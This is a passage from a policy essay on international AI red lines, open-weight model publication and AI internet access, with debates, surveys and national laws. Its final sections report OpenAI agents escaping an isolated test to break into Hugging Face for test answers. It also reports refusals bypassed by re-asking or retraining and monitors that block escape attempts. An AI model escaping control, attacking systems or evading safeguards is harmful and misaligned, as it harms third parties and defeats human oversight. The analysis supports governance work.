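| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Beijing | "substantially increase the ability of actors" | Outcome |
| Cyberattacks | Beijing | "able to autonomously execute" | Capability |
| Deception of designers or regulators | Beijing | "able to consistently cause" | Capability |
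| Nuclear command | Global Call | "delegation" of launch authority or critical decisions | Act |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Global Call | use "without meaningful human control" | Act |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Global Call | "use" for either purpose | Act |
| Posing as a human | Global Call | "deceive users into believing" | Outcome |
| Malicious cyber use | Global Call | "uncontrolled release" of agents "capable of disrupting" infrastructure | Act, with a capability as scope condition |
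| Weapons of mass destruction | Global Call | systems that "facilitate" their development | Outcome |
| Self-replication | Global Call | "capable of replicating" | Capability |
| Termination | Global Call | systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" | Capability |
| Children's safety | Global Call, added later | "use" to generate abuse material or manipulate minors | Act |
| Mass persuasion | Global Call, added later | "used to manipulate", by systems that "exceed human expert levels" | Act, with a capability as scope condition |

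Of the fifteen limits, seven restrict acts, five restrict capabilities and three restrict outcomes. Two of the seven limits on acts apply only to systems with a certain capability. A few limits could be classified differently. Help with weapons is an outcome, but testers can estimate it before release by comparing what novices achieve with and without a model, which turns it into a capability score. The limit on posing as a human would become a limit on acts if it required every chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot.

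A red line can prohibit a specific act and still not be bright, because words like "unduly", "meaningful" and "mass" leave room for argument. The ban on handing launch authority to an AI system is the clearest item on either list, though the same sentence also covers "critical" command decisions, a looser category.

The campaign's revisions have not always made its wording more precise. Its cyber example now also covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can "systematically" patch them. To apply this standard, the parties would have to compare two speeds that are both changing.

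### "Capable of replicating"

Suppose a developer asks a model to copy itself to another machine on an isolated test network, and it succeeds in three attempts out of ten. Whether the model counts as "capable of replicating" depends on how often it must succeed, how well defended the other machine is and how much help the testers may give. A ban on unapproved copying doesn't require these judgments, because a breach occurs only when a copy starts running somewhere that no person authorised. The tests don't breach the ban, since the developer approved them.

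The two versions also cover different systems. A powerful model that has never tried to copy itself might break the capability rule, while a crude computer worm would break the act-based rule unless a scope condition excluded it.

There is still a good reason to write "capable of", because a ban on the act of copying is breached only once the copy exists, when it may be too late to recall it. The essay on the OECD site argues that developers should prove in advance that a system will stay within the line, because fines and prison sentences cannot undo a permanent loss of human control. It concedes that developers probably could not prove this for many systems built on current language models. Taken literally, the standard would therefore keep many existing products off the market, making it very hard to get governments to agree.

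According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define than power seeking because copying involves identifiable actions. A system that seeks more computing power to finish a harmless task is gaining a kind of power, and perhaps so is one that writes a persuasive answer. The essay suggests prohibiting any action that gives the system "substantially greater capability" to achieve future goals, but "substantially" is no easier to judge than "unduly".

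Its general remedy is to specify what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Courts do something similar with vague laws, but rival states have no court to decide the cases, so they would have to agree on each one.

### The argument on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Segerie's account of the Security Council debate. He was glad of the campaign overall, but none of its lines seemed "very red" to him. He singled out Guterres's demand that AI never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka argued that current systems already help a little with biological weapons, so the demand would seem to require an immediate ban on all AI development.

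Segerie replied that the wording was Guterres's, not the campaign's. He said that putting a specific red line in the call would probably have killed the project, and that even the core team had been unsure how to word one. He referred Habryka to the examples on the website.

Habryka answered that almost none of the campaign's examples had a clear trigger. AI already helps with mass surveillance, many systems already pose as people, and models keep improving on tests of self-replication. He invented three red lines, against AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that spreads inaccurate information, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He said all three were terrible policies, but no different in form from the campaign's examples. He expected conflict when signatories discovered that they had endorsed different things.

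Segerie accepted that limits on behaviour have a troublesome grey area, but he argued that people can create a threshold where none exists. Safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft set a maximum chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year. The figure could have been ten times higher or lower, but he cared only that there was one. An AI treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to set and update the numbers.

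Habryka objects both that the lines are unclear and that AI has already crossed them. But a clear line can still work after people have crossed it. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of atmospheric nuclear tests before they agreed in 1963 to stop. So existing surveillance is no argument against banning mass surveillance, although the vagueness of "mass" is. Habryka is more convincing on the limits on capabilities and outcomes, which make up more than half of the two lists combined, and least convincing on nuclear launch authority, where it is fairly clear what would cross the line.

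Segerie is right that an arbitrary limit can hold, as the twelve-mile territorial sea does. But the nuclear comparison leaves out how engineers check whether a plant meets the limit. They break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the chance of each and combine them. If a pump fails one year in a hundred, and its backup independently fails one time in a hundred when needed, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method depends on being able to specify and bound the ways a system can fail. Nobody can yet do that for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. Two honest experts might put the risk from the same system at 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, with no agreed way to resolve the difference.

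Nuclear regulators can shut down a plant whose operator refuses to comply, but a technical body under an AI treaty would need rival states to accept each new numerical limit.

Segerie has since moved somewhat closer to his critic's position. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, he wrote that it was time to set out the red lines more clearly, along with the conditions for lifting a pause.

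### What experts told the Oxford survey

A year before the Global Call, researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what limits they would support (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any.

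The survey defined a red line as a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. A developer could cross a "capability threshold", by contrast, if it had adequate safeguards. Both are limits on capability, so support for red lines in this survey is weak evidence of support for limits on acts.

Participants supported having red lines (an average of 1.01), capability thresholds (1.13) and limits on estimated risk (1.07), but gave only weak support to thresholds for training compute (0.28). They favored using red lines to decide whether to pause development (0.93) more than using capability thresholds for the same purpose (0.50). If a system crossed a red line, they wanted the company to tell an independent public body (1.35) and to pause development and deployment until the system was back within the limit (1.27).

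The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). But they also agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). Support for numerical thresholds was only moderate (0.62), and about a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed.

One result does concern an act, releasing a model's weights. Participants from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42), while other participants tended to favour them (0.52).

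The sample was not representative of AI experts worldwide. Of those who gave their location, 31% lived in the United States, 16% in Britain and 14% in France. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have encouraged participants to think they were.

### What national laws prohibit

Legislators have mostly restricted what people do with AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI and sorted them much as the table above does. Ninety restrict a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. One of the five researchers works at The Future Society,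 which helps run the Global Call.

None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. About half of the limits on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability. The capability limits are also concentrated in a few places, with ten in the United Arab Emirates, six in Australia and three in India.

The jurisdictions also word similar fears very differently. To prevent a loss of human control, Emirati ethics principles state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to switches that can stop a system in real time. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, while an EU code sets out when developers should not proceed. There is therefore no shared national rule that a treaty could simply copy.

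Enforcement is weaker still, as about 56% of the prohibitions don't specify how a breach would be detected. Most of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight provide for an outside monitor. Absolute bans do worse than average, with 27 of 39 specifying no means of detection.

The study found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. It did not cover the United States or China, or defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. It therefore shows what most governments find easy to write into civilian law, but not what the two leading AI powers would accept.

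Schwab and colleagues see the emphasis on uses as a weakness, because a regulator can test a capability before release but can punish misuse only afterwards. This is a fair criticism of a ban on surveillance or fraud, but it applies less to earlier acts, such as publishing a model's weights or giving a system control of a bank account, because a government can require permission for them in advance. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call's examples mention weights, internet access or money by name. The closest they come is the ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents for cyberattacks.

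## Publishing a model's weights

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers or, under contract, on a cloud company's. Customers send requests and get answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The developer loses that control once it publishes the weights.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets people use and modify them almost freely. The US government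 has since lifted its order on Anthropic. No order could have switched off GLM-5.2 in the same way, because nobody controls all the copies.

### What publication hands over

If a developer deletes its download page, other people still have their copies of the weights and can make more. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

Publishing the weights also removes most safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans on users all require control over access to the model. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often remove the refusals with further training. Sometimes they don't need to. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking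 tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost over $1 million at 2025 prices. Most amateurs couldn't afford to buy the chips but could rent them, and a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy them. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal computer.

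The features that make publication risky also make it useful. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and no provider can change or retire the copy it runs. The news and information company Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen on its own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Some safety research also requires access to weights.

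### The steps from secrecy to open download

Developers can release a model in stages, and only the later ones involve giving anyone else the file.

| Step | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Yes |
| Chosen partners | Usually the developer | Yes |
| Paid access | The developer, or a cloud company under contract | Yes |
| Licensed weights | Approved recipients | Only if they all comply |
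| Open download | Anyone | No |

The first three steps differ mainly in who may send requests. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar scheme, Daybreak. According to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House began deciding in July which organisations could get such early access. A developer could expand access from ten users to ten million without any obvious break, and could reverse every step.

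The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to treating openness as a choice between two options. It proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that do well in a risk assessment. That may be sensible policy, but it doesn't remove the break between the last two rows of the table. A list of approved recipients is finite, and a developer can at least ask everyone on it to delete the file.

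Negotiators could ban developers from letting the weights leave their control, or only from letting the public download them. The first rule would apply earlier and protect more, but it would also prohibit ordinary arrangements with cloud companies unless it included exceptions. The second needs fewer exceptions, and outsiders can check compliance by trying to download the weights. However, it would allow a company to give the weights to 500 licensees, any of whom might leak them.

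The line should also depend on whether the weights file has been published, not on what the developer calls the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July but said it would release the weights only at the end of the month. For those two weeks, the model was a paid service with unpublished weights.

Legal definitions can make even this step ambiguous. US export law treats technology as "published" if the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further. A company might offer its weights to anyone under a licence that forbids sharing them, then argue that it had not published them. A treaty could avoid this argument by making public access to the file the only test.

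### What happened with GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and said it would hold back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights that month, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It looked for misuse between releases, and by November it reported no strong evidence of any.

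Each of these releases was irreversible and easy to date. But together they split one large decision into four smaller ones, each publishing a model two or three times the size of the last. A developer could try to get past a limit on publication gradually in the same way. The limit's scope condition would set the scale at which it applies, and publishing a covered model would still be a breach, however small the step.

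OpenAI also could not control when others would release a similar model. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original less than three months later.

Meta tried the licensed route with LLaMA in February 2023. It gave the weights, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users supply to one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, so the leak had much the same effect as publishing the weights. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

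### Leaks, theft and distillation

LLaMA's leak raises the question of who would have broken a ban on publication, since Meta chose the recipients and somebody else posted the file. The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked one of its models. A treaty could hold a government responsible for every leak from its territory, which would be clear but harsh. It could instead cover only leaks that followed careless security, but then the parties would have to agree on what counts as careless. There is a good case for the harsh rule, because otherwise a government that wanted to publish a model could arrange for it to leak.

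Stolen weights usually stay secret, since a spy agency that steals them has good reason to keep them to itself, but the theft still gives one more party a powerful model. The RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. A ban on publishing weights would not cover theft or a model kept secret in this way.

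Distillation spreads a model's abilities without transferring its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600.

American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a far larger scale. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and in July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a joint letter in which a group of technology companies replied that policymakers should not confuse distillation,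 which they said every major laboratory uses, with unlawful copying. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

Companies can make distillation harder. In October 2026, Anthropic changed its service to hide more of its models' reasoning and to detect bulk extraction. According to company figures relayed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90 to 99% and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It could do this only because the model ran on its own machines. Someone distilling a published model doesn't need an account that the company could ban.

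Even if everyone obeyed a limit on publishing weights, abilities could still spread by other routes, such as theft and distillation. The limit would slow that spread, because a thief has to defeat a company's security and distillation produces an imperfect imitation, while anyone can download the original model once its weights are published. A limit on distillation would be a much worse bright line, because someone would have to decide how much use of another model's output is too much.

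### Which weights a rule would cover

A limit on publication needs to specify which models it covers, since even Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Because publication can't be undone, mistakes in setting that scope are more harmful than mistakes in a rule about paid access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that a model that passes under "a badly drawn line" spreads worldwide. If testers underestimate a closed model's capabilities, its developer can restrict it later.

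A published model can also become more capable after the test, as people retrain it, connect it to tools and find better ways to prompt it. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A model might score 95 against a limit of 100 on publication day, and 105 a year later. A model above the limit would then be in circulation even though nobody had published one. Negotiators could leave a margin for this, but some harmless models would then have to stay private.

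The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted all published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since restricting them would do little when rivals could download a model at least as powerful.

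That second exemption made the threshold depend on other developers' releases, so each stronger open model would have freed more closed ones from control. The first exemption created an odd incentive, because a developer could escape the controls on its weights by publishing them. CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this encouraged countries with restricted access to American technology to turn to open models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

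The exemption for what is already public reveals a weakness in treating publication as a difference in kind. The first open model at a given level of capability may change the world a lot, but by the tenth, another release changes very little. If a government allowed one dangerous release by mistake, it would have trouble defending a ban on the next model of the same strength.

A rule that lists covered models by name also has to specify when a modified version becomes a different model. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Rio de Janeiro's city government built one on Qwen. A US defence bill tries to cover such cases by restricting "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs derive "substantially" from listed Chinese ones, but the meaning of "substantially" is open to dispute.

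### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest could be done by a technically minded novice, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

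AISI got the higher figure by testing the models on simulated company networks. An attack on one of these networks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. Nobody was defending them, so a model that succeeds in the test might still fail against a well-guarded company.

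The estimate covers cyber ability only, and it may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI does not claim to know when open-weight models will match them. The gap between open and closed models is also hard to forecast. In April 2024, Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* listed rising costs and secrecy as reasons it might grow, but in December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

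This is very little time for a treaty. The talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban took eight years. If negotiators had set the limit in February 2026 at the level of that month's best closed models on AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 would have reached it by June, according to AISI's results.

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which suggests another kind of limit. A rule could let developers publish a model's weights only after a comparable closed model had been on sale for, say, twelve months. The waiting period would be easy to check, and defenders would know how long they had. The parties would still have to agree on what "comparable" meant, but a mistake would move a release by a few months rather than determine whether it happened.

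### The argument over limits

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter against a ban on open weights (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI signed a few days later. The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede such models the single greatest potential threat to America's lead.

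*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a less commercial reason for publishing weights. It argues that an AI system can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that if AI becomes central to life, people without that option will depend on a few companies' rules. The post concedes that open weights also remove the gatekeeper who might stop a criminal.

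Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. But he rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects broad access to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

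All of them have a commercial interest. Anthropic charges for access to closed models, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. Whether open weights help attackers more than defenders doesn't depend on those interests, and the answer probably differs by field. A software company can patch a flaw that an open-weight model finds, sometimes within hours, but nobody can vaccinate the public against a new virus that quickly. This favours a scope condition based on biological ability over one based on general intelligence, although it would leave cyberattacks to other rules.

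Others want limits aimed specifically at China. An August 2026 CNAS article argues that the Chinese military's use of Chinese models threatens Americans, and that the spread of these models among American firms is displacing domestic open-source developers. In reply to such proposals, Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models does nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Copies of the models would remain available to everyone else.

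### American policy in late 2026

The United States does not restrict the publication of weights. The White House has a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models' cyber abilities before release, but it exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government may still review an open-weight model after a breakthrough in its capabilities, and that companies and officials may disagree about which closed models count as "most advanced".

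The scheme tests models that a developer can withdraw and exempts open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw. That would be backwards if irreversibility were the main concern. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement that open-weight models are not yet dangerous enough to require testing. Based on AISI's figures, that judgement will hold for only a matter of months.

Officials have concentrated on Chinese models that are already public. They have considered requiring American companies that use these models to say so on their websites. By 20 November the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Bills in Congress would bar federal agencies and the Defense Department from using Chinese models, but publishing the models would remain lawful.

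A law against publication would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence before someone may publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify. They are numbers produced by a training process, and no one reads them for their meaning, but they are still information that a company wants to share.

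Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers publishing weights, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts have required such protections in film censorship, including quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Both would be hard to provide if the evidence concerned biological weapons. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) holds that an agreement with a foreign state cannot override constitutional rights. China might therefore reasonably question whether the United States could comply with a treaty it had signed.

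### Chinese policy in late 2026

Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

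China also gains a lot from openness. Free models bring its start-ups attention and foreign users. Chip shortages make it hard for Chinese companies to serve customers while training new models, and Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see open weights as partly a response to that shortage. They expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

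In July 2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of certain models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters already have to register some transfers before the final rules are issued.

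Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS that October, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models, with consequences for the foreign governments and companies that use them. The shift is uncertain because the draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. That promise suggests that publishing new weights would count as an export and need permission, but that permission would often be easy to get.

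Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. These tests are unusual because they depend on a model's training data and whom it serves, so nobody has to measure how capable it is. A regulator with access to the company could apply them fairly easily, but a foreign government could not see the training data. A very dangerous model trained on ordinary data would also pass. The tests therefore suit a state protecting its secrets better than two states trying to limit a shared danger.

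### A limit that would bind China more

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI publish American open-weight models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. A ban on publishing frontier weights would therefore do little harm to the leading American companies and take away one of their Chinese rivals' main advantages.

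In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) says an American proposal could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. He wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on domestic open-weight models, partly so that both countries would have something to give up. That would make the bargain fairer, but it would also create more of the open-weight models the bargain is meant to limit, along with companies that would lobby against it.

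The 1963 test ban offers some support for his worry, since France and China, which refused to sign it, had younger nuclear programmes than the United States and the Soviet Union. The Chinese government might want American chips in return for limiting the release of weights, since the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish them. Amodei regards keeping those chips from China as the most effective protection, so the people most worried about open weights may be the least willing to make that trade.

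A tacit limit is easier to imagine. If China decides for its own reasons not to publish the weights of its strongest models, and the leading American companies continue to withhold theirs for commercial reasons, both countries will be keeping to the same limit without having negotiated it. Each could see that the other was keeping to it. The limit would be fragile, because a single company in either country could gain users by breaking it.

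### What outsiders can see

A developer that publishes weights wants people to find them, so it usually posts them on a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can see the date, read the licence and download the file. A rival government would know within hours and could test the model itself, so the two sides would be arguing about the same file instead of estimating each other's secrets. But by then the breach would be permanent. To determine the model's score before release, the developer would have to let foreign inspectors test it.

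Private transfers are much harder to detect. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives or can be sent over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second) in a little over six hours. A company could give that file to an ally's army without it appearing on any public page. Use is also hard to detect. American officials have considered requiring companies to disclose that they run Chinese models on their own systems, and they would have less reason to do so if outsiders could already tell.

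An anonymous upload falls between these cases. Anyone can see that the weights are public, and experts may be able to match them to a known model, especially if the developer has hidden an identifying mark in them, as Mistral had in its leaked model. But the experts may be unable to tell whether a thief, a careless customer or the developer posted the file.

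## Giving an AI system open internet access or control of money

An operator (whoever runs the system) that gives an AI system internet access or control of money still controls its copy of the model, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. The operator can usually withdraw either permission, so it can correct a mistake. It can also grant either permission in part, which lets it expand the permission gradually without taking any step that looks decisive.

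### The early advice to keep AI offline

Many researchers who worried about advanced AI once assumed that a careful developer would keep it off the internet. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an isolated system that only answers questions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that people are the weak point of such confinement, because a clever system might persuade its keepers to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had tested this in 2002 by playing the AI in two text conversations. Both opponents let him out, though they had expected to refuse.

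Developers moved away from the advice in small steps. In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a research model that could search the web and follow links. Its developers thought the risk was very low, partly because the model could not fill in forms. They wrote that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer.

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to the American public. Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed in February 2023, and in March OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to live web pages and to services such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, could use a web browser itself, clicking buttons and filling in forms. It asked the user to enter passwords and card details, and to confirm each order before it was placed.

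Public chatbots have read the live web since 2022 and used outside services since 2023. AI went online gradually rather than on a single day, as each product did slightly more than the last. Users wanted the additions because a model without internet access cannot look up today's news or book a train.

### Degrees of internet access

| Degree of access | What the system can do | What can leave the operator's computers |
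|---|---|---|
| Stored pages | Read copies that the operator saved earlier | Nothing |
| Approved sites | Use the sites on a list | Whatever those sites accept |
| Live reading | Request any public page | The requests themselves |
| Sending and posting | Submit forms, write messages, upload files | Almost anything |
| Acting without review | All of the above, with nobody approving each step | Almost anything |

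The clearest line is between reading stored pages and every other kind of internet access, because a system that reads stored pages sends nothing out. When a system reads the live internet, every request it makes sends information out. If it searches for two companies' names and the word "merger", for example, the search engine's operator can see that someone is interested in a possible merger between them.

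A list of approved sites can also allow more than the operator intended. An operator might approve Hugging Face because developers download models and data from it, but users can also publish files there. In a technical account of its July 2026 incident, OpenAI reports that some of its agents used their controlled web access to create a repository, a shared folder of files, on Hugging Face during unrelated research on 26 May.

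OpenAI used several of these degrees of access at once. Some of its research tasks ran without internet access, while others had a limited browser or could download software packages. If a foreign government had asked whether OpenAI's agents had internet access, OpenAI could have truthfully answered yes or no, depending on the task.

A rule might forbid only "unsupervised" access, but supervision comes in degrees. A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the system work or read the record afterwards. The operator can also leave the monitoring to software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that checks what a model is about to do during a test. If the model seems to be trying to escape, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Presumably, most runs trigger no alert and no person reviews them.

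People could not read every record of what AI models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. Anthropic first scanned for transcripts with signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it found.

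Supervisors can also misjudge what they see. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a test. These agents were supervised in the ordinary sense, because the staff on call investigated, traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

"Unsupervised" therefore belongs to a second scale, separate from the one in the table, and even access to stored pages can be more or less supervised. The strictest form of supervision, in which a person must approve each request before it is sent, would be clear enough. But an agent may make hundreds of requests to plan one holiday, so that rule would make most agents unworkable as products.

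### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its products use. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had got online anyway and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

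According to the technical account, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, eleven days after the agents went online, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

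Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a capable victim could learn about an attack. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. It concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole attack, but could not tell which model was involved, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

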